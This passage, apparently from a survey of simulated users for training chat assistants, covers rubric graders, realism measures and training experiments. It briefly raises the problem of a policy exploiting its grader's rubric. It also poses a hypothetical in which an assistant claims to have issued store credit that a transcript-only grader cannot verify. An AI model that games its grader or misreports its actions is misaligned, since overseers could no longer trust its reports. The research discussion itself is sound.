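Other branches can also help with writing the rubric. *RubricEM* (2026), which trains research agents that use a search tool, has a model propose new criteria after comparing several attempts at the same question. It then scores each attempt against the current set of criteria. Comparing attempts should produce criteria that separate them, which GRPO needs, but it may miss faults they all share. If the shop's assistant grants the refund in every branch, comparing the branches gives the model little reason to propose a criterion against it.

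### When the simulated user is also the grader

The cheapest grader is the model that already plays the user. Baruch and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for both roles in their counselling experiments. However, the two roles may share blind spots. If a model rates a certain kind of apology as convincing, its simulated customer will calm down in response and its grader will award points for it.

Gong and colleagues designed their test to avoid this by requiring the simulator, the grader and the assistant to come from different model families. But their main experiment uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as both simulator and grader, and also as one of the assistants. They note that the simulator's prompt does not contain the rubric, and they ran a check with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader.

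Changing the grader does not affect the labels that the simulator produces, such as the user's emotion at each turn. On one set of personas, Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed that emotion correctly 42% of the time, compared with 20% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be better at reading emotions, but it may also have benefited from guessing labels written by the same model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at identifying the user's unstated intent, at 80% compared with 47%.

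#### Satisfaction scores from the simulator

A simulator can also report how satisfied its character is. In *EIBench*, the simulator updates the user's attitude to the assistant and level of negative emotion after every reply. The final state determines the main reward, and each change gives a reward for that turn. This identifies helpful and harmful replies without a separate grader, but it measures only how the user feels. That is not enough for a shop's assistant, which must also follow the refund rule.

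Hong and colleagues compared a simulated user's judgments with those of a separate reward model trained on real users' choices. After each reply, the simulated user rated progress towards the goal and three other aspects of the experience, then decided whether to continue or leave. The reward model ranked seven assistants by comparing their replies, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of conversations in which each assistant resolved the simulated user's problem.

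With only seven assistants, that figure is imprecise, and the two disagreed. The outside grader ranked Qwen3.7-Max first, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro resolved the most conversations (41.4% against 37.5%). Claude Opus 4.8 had an average resolution rate but the highest share of users who gave up, at 4.7%. Training requires agreement about two branches of one conversation, which agreement about which assistants are better on average doesn't guarantee.

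*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulators to form a private assessment of the assistant before they write. On SimulatorArena, which compares results from simulated users with people's ratings, a simulator with 4 billion parameters reached a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. The improvement came mainly from document writing and was not statistically significant in mathematics. A correlation of 0.38 is too weak to rely on for single conversations. The private assessment also seemed to make the simulators more cautious about criticising the assistant, which is a problem when they are used to score satisfaction.

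#### Grading the user separately

An assistant may score low because the simulated user behaved poorly. *ToolTurns* (2026) notes that its rubrics for the assistant assume a reasonable user, so it uses a separate grader to score the simulated user on seven qualities, including realism and contextual awareness. The overall score is a weighted sum.

One of the seven criteria, with a weight of 0.15, is whether the user's messages help resolve the original request. A simulated customer who is told to give the purchase date only when asked, or to argue after a refusal, could lose points for following those instructions. The shop would do better to check that the simulator followed its instructions and discard the conversation if it didn't.

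### Filtering conversations with a rubric

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an early large-scale use of rubrics on simulated conversations. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K2, collected more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. It created thousands of agents with different sets of tools, and gave each of their tasks a rubric listing success criteria, expected patterns of tool use and checkpoints. Language models with various personas played the users. Another model simulated the tools, including occasional failures. A grading model then compared each conversation with the task's rubric, and Moonshot kept only those that met the success criteria.

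The pipeline produced tens of thousands of training examples, and Moonshot reports that fine-tuning on this kind of data significantly improved tool use. Moonshot also ran some tasks, especially in programming, with real software, where tests could check the results objectively.

A filter that requires a pass on every criterion needs a rule for criteria that never come up. If the shop counted (c) as failed in those cases, it would discard every conversation with a calm customer. Counting it as passed would skew the data toward calm customers. Suppose 50 of 100 customers press, and the assistant holds firm with only 20 of those 50 but does everything else right in all 100 conversations. The filter keeps those 20 conversations and all 50 calm ones, so calm customers make up 71% of the training data instead of 50%. The shop could correct this by keeping equal numbers of each kind.

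Moonshot's next major report, *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), describes keeping K2's approach to fine-tuning but giving rubrics a larger role in reinforcement learning. Grading models give conversations, programming, search and other work fine-grained scores rather than only a pass or fail. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make it harder for the model being trained to exploit any one of them. K2 already used rubrics in reinforcement learning, with the model comparing pairs of its own answers. Moonshot continually updated the model's grading ability on tasks with checkable answers to keep its judgement from drifting.

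Other developers still filter, often with stricter evidence of success. *WRIT* generates each task with the correct actions and final database state, so it can verify the outcome without a grader's opinion. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), which trains agents on simulated software, has a model check nine requirements and give one yes-or-no verdict. A single verdict is convenient for filtering but doesn't show which requirement the agent failed.

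### Do graders agree with people?

There is little evidence about long conversations. The psychiatrist's grades in Weilnhammer and colleagues' mental-health tests are some of the best evidence available, but those conversations had at most ten exchanges.

For *PersonaForge* (2026), three experts independently graded 60 simulated conversations with the same rubrics and five-point scale as the grading model. The paper concludes that the model is a reliable substitute for human graders. However, the sample deliberately included a wide range of scores, and it is easier to agree that an excellent conversation beats a terrible one than to rank two similar ones, as sibling branches often are. A second grading model also confirmed the paper's main result, which is useful but cannot rule out a mistake that both models make.

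Agreement on close comparisons looks much weaker. In Hong and colleagues' test with 800 pairs, 18 general-purpose models working without the profile picked the reply the user had favoured only 55% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The specially trained grader reached 77% and human annotators 83%. On 166 pairs that Huang and colleagues had set aside, the grader using CARE's rubrics chose the reply people preferred in 59% of cases, chose the other in 29%, and declared a tie in the rest. The CARE assistant still improved a great deal, so a grader can be wrong quite often and provide a useful training signal, provided its mistakes aren't all biased in the same direction.

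Absolute scores can also depend heavily on the grader. On EMPA, a test of empathy over whole conversations, the same CARE assistant scored 95.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader, 83.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.4 with GPT-5.5. All three graders ranked it above the earlier methods. A developer can therefore put more trust in comparisons made by the same grader than in a fixed pass mark such as 80.

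*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares model graders with clinicians. As its title indicates, a grader and a person may reach the same verdict for different reasons. This matters for training because the policy will learn whatever the grader responds to.

*UserProxyBench* (2026), which grades simulated users, compared a rubric's grades with the record of what happened. In its telecom tasks, the user has to carry out certain actions on a phone. According to the record, the simulator missed a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, yet in 23 of those 54 it passed every criterion that applied. In 20 conversations with a missed action, the grader applied a directly relevant criterion and still marked it as passed. In one published example, the simulator said that a picture message had gone through, although the last check had reported a failure.

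An assistant can make the same kind of claim. If it tells the customer it has issued store credit, a grader who reads only the conversation may pass (d), so the shop should also check the order database.

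## How closely simulated users resemble people

A simulated customer who says a picture message went through, when the last check reported a failure, may still sound entirely natural. Sounding natural is only one way to resemble a person, and simulators often manage it without the others. Realism has three levels:

- A *message* is realistic if readers would take it for a real user's.
- A *dialogue* is realistic if the simulated user keeps to the goal, limits and manner of the person it represents.
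- A *population* is realistic if the simulated users vary as real users do and respond in each way about as often.

Suppose the refund customer answers the first refusal with "ugh ok fine, thanks anyway". The message sounds human, but the dialogue is unfaithful if her instructions tell her to press twice. If the instructions leave the choice to her, the dialogue is fine. But if 1,000 simulated customers all give in like this, while 300 of 1,000 real ones would object, the simulated population is wrong even though each dialogue is plausible on its own.

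### Convincing messages, wrong decisions

In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested simulators against real customer-service conversations from a mobile app. They counted a conversation as a conversion if the user gave contact details to the business, which happened in 51.24% of the 3,866 test conversations.

To test how human simulated users seemed, annotators compared 500 pairs of dialogues. Each pair had one dialogue with a real user and one with a simulated user who had the same profile. The annotators identified the real user more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the simulated user, and 61.8% of the time when a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on real dialogues did. After reinforcement learning turned the fine-tuned model into TRACER-7B, the rate fell to 49.5%, which is no better than guessing.

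The annotators also marked what seemed non-human about the simulated users. The table gives the share of dialogues with each fault.

| Fault | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | Fine-tuned only | TRACER-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typos, slang or other imperfections | 96.6% | 98.8% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| Too much information at once | 87.2% | 78.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Too cooperative | 81.0% | 85.8% | 30.4% | 27.2% |
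| Sentences too neatly structured | 43.4% | 50.6% | 29.6% | 17.0% |
| Out of character | 38.4% | 46.2% | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| Mechanical replies | 8.0% | 82.4% | 13.8% | 4.4% |

The annotators' guide listed typos and piecemeal information as signs of a human, so these figures partly reflect those instructions. Excessive cooperation was the most common fault that remained after training. More than a quarter of TRACER-7B's dialogues still had it, even though annotators could no longer tell the model's dialogues from real ones.

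The fine-tuned model's results differed widely between levels. It came fairly close to passing as human, but only 12.2% of its conversations ended in a conversion. Among the general-purpose models, the rate ranged from 5.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 79.7% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. A business testing a sales assistant on these simulators could get customers who almost never agree or who usually do, depending on the model it chose. TRACER-7B, which was trained with rewards for following the course and outcome of real conversations, converted 50.5% of the time.

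A simulator can get the overall rate right and still produce unfaithful individual dialogues. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 40.8% was not wildly wrong, but its outcomes matched those of the real users it simulated only 56.4% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. TRACER-7B's outcomes matched 79.2% of the time. That figure may be somewhat high for ordinary customers, who are probably harder to predict, because Chen and colleagues built the test from groups of similar users and favoured groups whose members had mostly made the same decision.

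### People and simulators on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people took the place of τ-bench's simulated customers. The researchers collected three human conversations for each of 165 retail and airline tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. They summarised the comparison in a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100:

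$$
\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}
$$

The first four components compare behaviour:

- $D_1$, communication style, such as message length and politeness
- $D_2$, how much information the user gives and how early
- $D_3$, expressions of uncertainty, questions and pushback
- $D_4$, signs of frustration, accusations and changes of approach

ECE is the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people, averaged over five bands of task difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers.

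Each behavioural component averages several features. If a feature has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$
100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}
$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

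The table shows scores for people, the best simulator and three others. The scores for people come from comparing one batch of participants with another.

| User | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | $D_3$ | $D_4$ | Eval | ECE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
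| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |

Simulated users differ from people most in style. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, began with "Sure!", gave both details in a full sentence and added that it did not remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight.

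Most of the general-purpose models made the agent's job easier, giving it a higher success rate than it had with people. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The four models trained specially to simulate users or write like humans produced lower success rates, which the researchers attribute to trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

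Simulated users also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance. The success rates come from τ-bench's automatic check, which is imperfect. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful.

GPT-4o's success rates differed from people's by 0.096, slightly more than the 0.081 difference between two batches of participants, but its style was among the least human. A simulator can therefore give a roughly correct success rate without writing realistic messages.

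The people in the comparison group were acting out written instructions, and a language model removed conversations in which they played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. Real customers are probably less orderly, so the true gap between simulated users and customers may be larger. $D_4$ is also a weaker measure than it sounds because it counts certain words in all of a user's messages, whether or not the agent has just made an error.

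### Real conversations in 16 domains

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu from the one behind MUSE) uses existing chat logs instead of role-playing participants. Its framework, *realsim*, contains about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and another public collection, LMSYS-1M, across 16 domains including cybersecurity, nutrition, job applications and songwriting. A model summarised what each user wanted, and seven simulators then pursued the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

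The framework compares real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions: the user's intent, feedback, emotion, personal information, knowledge, message length, language and errors. For the first four, it uses the total variation distance, which is half the $L_1$ distance between the real and simulated shares of each label, scaled to 0–100.

Suppose 60% of real customers accept a refusal, 30% object and 10% leave, while 90% of simulated customers accept and 10% object. The distance is 30, because 30% of the simulated customers would have to respond differently for the shares to match.

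| Simulator | Words per conversation | Intent | Feedback | Emotion | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 90 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 418 | 28.3 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored persona | 2,102 | 14.9 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 |

Real users wrote 150 words per conversation. The prompted simulators wrote far more, praised the assistant more often, and revealed more about their supposed relationships and plans. Liu and colleagues conclude that evaluations with these simulators are likely to be too optimistic, which fits the inflated success rates on τ-bench.

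UserLM-8b was the closest to real users overall, but it had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat, the source of some of the test conversations. It also wrote too little, partly because a filter rejected any message longer than 25 words.

UserLM-8b's good result on Realsim is compatible with its index of only 62.0 on τ-bench, because the two tests measure different things. Realsim gives the simulator a loose goal and compares the overall mix of behaviour. A τ-bench task gives the simulator names, order details and conditions that the customer has to keep to, and UserLM-8b sometimes opened those conversations by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

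Matching averages can also hide a poor fit. With tailored personas, GPT-5.2 averaged 7.01 user turns per conversation, the same as real users, but its conversation lengths were distributed differently. Making the two distributions match would require lengthening or shortening its conversations by 1.23 turns on average.

The simulators also missed differences between domains. Real job applicants mostly asked the assistant to write or edit something, while GPT-4o-mini, playing an applicant, tended to ask how to do it. Real users expressed more sadness when writing songs and poems than when brainstorming brand names, a difference UserLM-8b did not reproduce.

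### Variety from one user to the next

Users differ a great deal even when they want the same thing. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with one of nine assistants on a mathematics problem or a document. They compared pairs of people who had the same assistant and the same problem or topic. In 41.9% of the 186 document pairs, the two people's ratings of the interaction were more than one point apart on a ten-point scale. In 35.3% of the 34 mathematics pairs, only one person reached the right answer. Some people rate more generously than others, but that can't explain the different answers. Simulating one user per task will therefore miss much of what can happen, even if the simulation represents that user perfectly.

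#### Measuring it

Many realism measures can't detect this lack of variety. The behavioural parts of the User-Sim Index compare averages, so a simulator that produced the same conversation every time could get full marks on them if that conversation matched the real averages. Pooling all the messages and comparing the shares of each kind can also miss the problem. Suppose 30 of 100 real customers object to every refusal and the other 70 never object. If every simulated customer has an independent 30% chance of objecting to each refusal, the pooled shares match. But only about 3% of the simulated customers would object to three refusals in a row, compared with 30% of the real ones.

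Comparing whole dialogues can solve this. Chen and colleagues put similar users into groups and, within each group, paired every simulated dialogue with a different real one so as to make the total difference as small as possible. With $n$ simulated dialogues $x_i$, $n$ real dialogues $y_j$ and a distance $d$ between two dialogues, the score is

$$
D = \min_{\sigma} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\bigl(x_i, y_{\sigma(i)}\bigr)
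$$

where $\sigma$ assigns each simulated dialogue its own real partner. Suppose one real customer accepts a refusal, one objects and one leaves, while all three simulated customers object. If $d$ is 0 for the same response and 1 for a different one, the score is 2/3, even though each simulated dialogue on its own has a perfect match among the real ones.

On this measure, where lower is better, the prompted simulators scored between 0.47 and 0.53 and TRACER-7B scored 0.36. However, the fine-tuned model that converted only 12.2% of the time scored almost as well, at 0.38. The distance depends on the meaning of the users' messages and is apparently little affected by the one message in which a user decides to share a phone number. A shop that cares about objections should also compare those directly.

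#### Similar phrasing and narrow openings

Simulated users also repeat themselves. In *ToolTurns*, an automatic checker flagged reused sentence patterns in 32.4% of 1,272 simulated user messages. When a reused pattern was the only fault, annotators preferred a reworded version in 27 of 47 cases, which is not clearly better than chance. So people who compare messages one pair at a time may not mind a pattern that makes the whole dataset monotonous.

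Opening messages matter most for variety because the rest of the conversation develops from them. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o's first messages varied less in wording than those of real users. Prompted simulators also put a larger share of their words into their opening messages. On a sample of 50 τ-bench tasks, GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. An assistant that always receives most of the details at the start gets little practice in asking for them.

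A simulator's large vocabulary is not evidence that its users are varied. On realsim's measure of lexical richness, which reflects how long a text continues before it starts repeating words, real users scored 59, the prompted simulators scored between 112 and 153, and UserLM-8b scored 21. Yet the prompted simulators' intents and feedback were less realistic than UserLM-8b's.

#### Raising the temperature

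A simple way to get more varied output is to raise the sampling temperature, $T$, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. If the model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, it samples that token with probability

$$
p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}
$$

Suppose a simulated customer's reply depends on a single token, with a 95% chance of acceptance and a 5% chance of an objection. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to 81% and 19%. If real customers object 30% of the time, this is closer to the real rate, but other unlikely tokens also become more common, including ones that give a wrong purchase date. This is because a higher temperature evens out all of the model's token probabilities without adding any information about how real customers differ.

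Sampling more conversations at the same temperature doesn't correct a wrong rate either. Chen and colleagues ran their fine-tuned simulator with five random seeds at a temperature of 0.7, and its conversion rate stayed near 12.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. They used the same temperature for every simulator, so their results don't show whether a higher one would have helped.

#### Giving each user a persona

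Evidence is mixed on using a pool of different personas, though this seems a more direct solution. Dou and colleagues had the most success, with profiles that described how a particular person wrote, asked questions and gave feedback. In mathematics, the profiles cut the average simulated message from 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for people. They also raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings of assistants from 0.61 to 0.77 in mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing.

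However, those profiles came from the same conversations the simulators were trying to reproduce. In mathematics, the fullest profiles even recorded which concepts the person had understood. A persona invented for a new customer has no such source. With longer profiles, the simulators also followed fewer of the instructions about how to interact. They often missed small traits, such as making grammar mistakes in documents or avoiding formal notation in mathematics.

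Invented personas can make simulated users even less like real ones. Liu and colleagues had a model write a persona to suit each task, such as a newly diagnosed adult for a question about diabetes. The distance from real users on personal information grew for all three prompted models, rising from 58.0 to 91.5 for GPT-5.2. This is probably because the simulators share details from their personas, while a real patient may just ask what to eat.

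Asking for human behaviour in the prompt has similar side effects. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports a test in which GPT-5-mini was told to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the share with a long dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

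Simulators with different personas can still behave alike, so a developer should run several personas on the same task and compare how their dialogues differ with how real users' dialogues differ.

### Safety tests and 20,000 real conversations

Safety tests also represent a population of situations that their designers chose. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared four published tests with more than 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. The tests use fixed prompts, some with scripted follow-ups, instead of simulated users who can respond, but they raise the same question of whether test results carry over to real use.

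On prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash failed between 0.4% and 11.27% of the time, depending on the test, while general-purpose models failed between 29.0% and 54.4%. In the real conversations, clinicians found no case of suicide risk in which Ash failed to provide crisis resources, but they did find three mentions of self-harm (0.015% of conversations) that did not trigger a crisis response.

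These rates are hard to compare because all the suicide and self-harm prompts are about danger, while most real conversations are not. A fairer figure is 0.38%, which is the three failures as a share of the conversations that a language model had flagged as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. The tests also used Ash's conversational model alone, while the live product has a separate classifier that displays crisis resources.

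The highest test figure, 11.27%, is the share of replies to 30 questions about suicide that were direct answers. It is also not a rate of harmful replies, because nearly half of those direct answers were to questions that clinicians had rated as low or very low risk, where a direct answer may be appropriate.

The real-world figure may be too low. Clinicians read only conversations that the language model had flagged and the classifier had missed, so they could not find failures that both had missed. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call the figure a lower bound. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

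The comparison shows that a failure rate on chosen prompts is a poor estimate of the failure rate in use, though it doesn't establish that the tests exaggerate the danger. Such estimates can be too low or too high. On τ-bench, simulated customers made the agent look better than it was with people, while a test made up of dangerous prompts can make a chatbot look worse than it usually is.

### How reliable the measures are

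Developers often ask a language model to judge how realistic a simulated user is. *ToolTurns* used GPT-4o-mini to score the user's side of 622 simulated dialogues and of human-written dialogues from API-Bank, an older test of tool use. The simulated users, played by Qwen3-32B, scored 0.851 out of 1, while the human-written ones scored 0.772, even after the researchers had removed 54 one-line items. On realism alone, the simulated users scored 0.766 and the human-written ones 0.610.

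The researchers note that the simulated dialogues were longer and had more follow-up questions, which score higher under the rubric, and that the judge seems to treat a wordy, cooperative style as fluent. They therefore do not conclude that their simulated users are more human than people. The human-written texts were often terse, sometimes had unnatural formatting, and involved a different assistant and different tools. They scored slightly higher on contextual awareness and clarity, which depend less on length.

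The judge also failed to penalise vagueness. As the simulated user, GPT-4o-mini mentioned about half as many specific names and other details per message as Qwen3-32B, but their overall scores were almost the same (0.858 and 0.862). A simulated user that gives no details can't make mistakes about them. If a judge rewards wordiness, cooperation and vagueness, choosing a simulator by that judge's scores could worsen the faults found on τ-bench.

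#### Planting faults on purpose

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (a different Zhou from the one behind ODYSSIM) tested the measures themselves in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026). They used real sessions in which people worked with an agent on apps, designs and other products. For each session, a model wrote a profile of the user, and GPT-5.6 Terra played that user with a new agent. They then repeated the session with one deliberate fault in the simulator's set-up and checked whether the faulty version scored lower on the measures.

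There were ten faults. The simulated user would

- favour one agent,
- carry over dissatisfaction with the original agent as a permanent trait,
- approve broken work,
- stop too early,
- state every requirement at the start,
- pursue a different goal,
- forget the original user's constraints,
- write in a contrasting style,
- debug the work for the agent, or
- switch language.

A suite of measures counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its measures scored the faulty versions reliably lower, with the 95% interval for the drop entirely above zero. The suite from Dou and colleagues and the one from SWE-Together, a test of coding agents, each detected six faults. VISTA, a simulation toolkit, detected five, and the User-Sim Index detected none. All four missed the simulated user who favoured one agent, although this fault changed the agents' scores and ranks. Some measures scored faulty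 versions higher than sound ones. VISTA's best measure almost always did so when the simulated users approved broken work.

The result for the User-Sim Index is weaker evidence against the index than it seems. Zhou and colleagues tested only its behavioural part, on whole populations and in sessions unlike the customer-service tasks it came from. That part mostly counts words and phrases, so it can miss a user who pursues the wrong goal in messages of ordinary length and politeness. Still, developers should not take a high score on it as evidence that simulated users keep to their assignments.

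#### A suite that covers all three purposes

Zhou and colleagues' own three-part suite detected all ten faults. L1 ranks agents by how often simulated users accept or reject their work, and compares this with a ranking based on real users' reactions. L2 compares the populations of simulated and real users on the kinds of message they send, conversation statistics such as length, reactions to the agent's errors, and the share of information that comes from the user. L3 compares each simulated session with the real one on goal, constraints and persona.

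The perfect score needs qualifying because the same team chose the faults and designed the suite. A fault counted as detected if just one measure picked it up, even if the effect was small. Users who stopped early scored lower than their sound counterparts in only 56% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The suite could reveal that a simulator has a fault, but the shop could not use it to pick out the bad conversations in a training set. With a threshold that let through 5% of the dialogues with faults in goal, constraints, persona, language or role, the suite's best measure kept only 10% of the sound ones.

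Two faults can also cancel out. GPT-5.6 Terra normally sent more messages than real users, so stopping it early made its conversation lengths more realistic and raised some population scores, even though the simulated users were leaving before the work was done.

Faithfulness to one user is hard to judge because a new agent may lead the conversation in a different direction. In one session, a real user who wanted to start a YouTube channel chose alternate history as the topic, while the simulated user chose internet mysteries. VISTA and SWE-Together gave full marks for keeping the goal, but Zhou and colleagues' judge found a major change. The real user seems to have picked the topic from an agent's suggestions, and might well have picked another from different suggestions. Another simulated user failed more clearly. The real user had repeatedly asked for an image in "HD 8k", but the simulated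 user dropped the requirement and approved a much smaller image.

#### Ranking six simulators

Zhou and colleagues then applied their suite to six simulators, using 351 real sessions from 348 users in 23 languages. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three parts, so a very low score on one part lowers the overall score sharply.

| Simulator | L1: ranking agents | L2: population | L3: individual dialogue | Overall |
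|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their method with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Their method with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Their method with GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's method with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led on all three parts. MIMESIS-9B, which Phan and colleagues trained to behave like real users, matched the population fairly well but was the least faithful to individual users. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most faithful to individuals but matched the population less well, and its messages contained code about three and a half times as often as real users' did. In one session, the real user complained that a video game overlay was "just like not updating", while the simulated user told the agent which line of code to fix.

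The ranking reflects differences in the information each simulator received as well as differences between the models. Zhou and colleagues' simulators got a detailed profile of the user's goal, constraints and manner, which L3 checks. MIMESIS-9B got only the text of the agent's replies and a goal based on the profile. The top two scores, 70 and 69, are also too close to show which simulator is better.

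The difference in L1 is easier to interpret. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents, the SimulatorArena method ranked 30 in the same order as real users' reactions did, compared with 26 for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who mainly wants to know which of two assistants people would prefer might therefore choose the SimulatorArena method, even though its simulated users are less realistic. With only nine agents compared, however, its advantage may not hold for other agents.

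## Which simulators produce assistants that work with people

Here, the *usefulness* of a simulator means how well an assistant trained with it does with people. If $\pi_q$ is the policy trained with simulator $q$, the usefulness of $q$ is $J_{\text{real}}(\pi_q)$, the policy's expected reward with real users. This differs from resemblance, which compares $q$ itself with people. A simulator that ranks finished assistants correctly may not be a good one to train with.

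A simulator that writes more like a person doesn't necessarily train a better assistant. A simulated refund customer who objects as often as real customers do could teach the shop's assistant to keep to the 30-day rule, even if the customer writes in flawless paragraphs. A customer who accepts every refusal could not teach this, even if they type exactly like a person.

Usefulness also depends on the starting model, the grader and the training method, so a fair comparison has to change only the simulator. This takes a lot of time and computing. In the main study of the question, each training run took about three days on eight processors and used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations, and the assistants still had to be tested with people.

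### One assistant, four simulators

Suh and colleagues started every assistant in their main comparison from Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO. Two grading models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, using one rubric for how well the assistant addressed the user's intent, how useful it was and how clearly it wrote. The average of the two scores was the reward. The four simulators all used the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B:

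- *Plain role-play.* The prompted model writes every user message. The prompt, which comes from CollabLLM, asks for vague requests at first and occasional mistakes.
- *Role-play with a real opening.* The first message comes from WildChat, and the prompted model writes the rest.
- *Role-play with personas.* The opening is real, and the prompt also includes a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience, careless typing or a habit of asking for things the assistant can't do.
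- *Trained simulator.* The opening is real, and a version of the model fine-tuned on the users' side of 268,636 WildChat conversations writes the rest.

The first test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations left out of WildChat's public release. The assistant writes the last reply to a recorded conversation, and graders check it against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation. Suh and colleagues used three grading models not used in training and took the majority verdict. An assistant won a comparison if its reply met more requirements than the other's, and a tie counted as half a win.

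| Simulator used in training | Wins against the starting model | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Trained simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Each win rate has a margin of error of just under three points. The trained simulator and role-play with a real opening differ only in how they produce the user's later messages, so they give the cleanest comparison. The assistant from the trained simulator won 60.0% of the time. Personas added little, as the assistant trained with them beat the one trained without them only 51.0% of the time. Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and got the same order, with win rates of 54.9%, 57.9%, 60.2% and 67.0% against the starting model.

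Compared with plain role-play, the trained simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those two areas depends mostly on solving the problem and less on dealing with the user.

### What people preferred

WildBench uses real users' requests, but no user responds to the replies being tested. Suh and colleagues ran a test with people, recruiting 283 participants to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic from a list, then worked for at least five turns with two unnamed assistants, whose replies appeared side by side. At each turn, the participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from it.

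| Comparison | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play against starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained simulator against starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained simulator against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the plain role-play simulator therefore made no detectable difference to people, although the interval is consistent with a small gain. The trained simulator produced a detectable but modest improvement, and people still preferred the competing assistant about four times in ten. Participants often described the trained simulator's assistant as natural and attentive to context, but some found its replies too long or too literary. They often called the plain role-play assistant stiff and prone to bullet points.

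The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning on users' messages. The only role-play version participants tried was the plain one, which also lacked the real opening that the trained simulator had. On WildBench, a real opening alone raised the win rate against the starting model from 55.4% to 59.9%. Participants might have found a smaller difference if the role-play version had been given the same opening.

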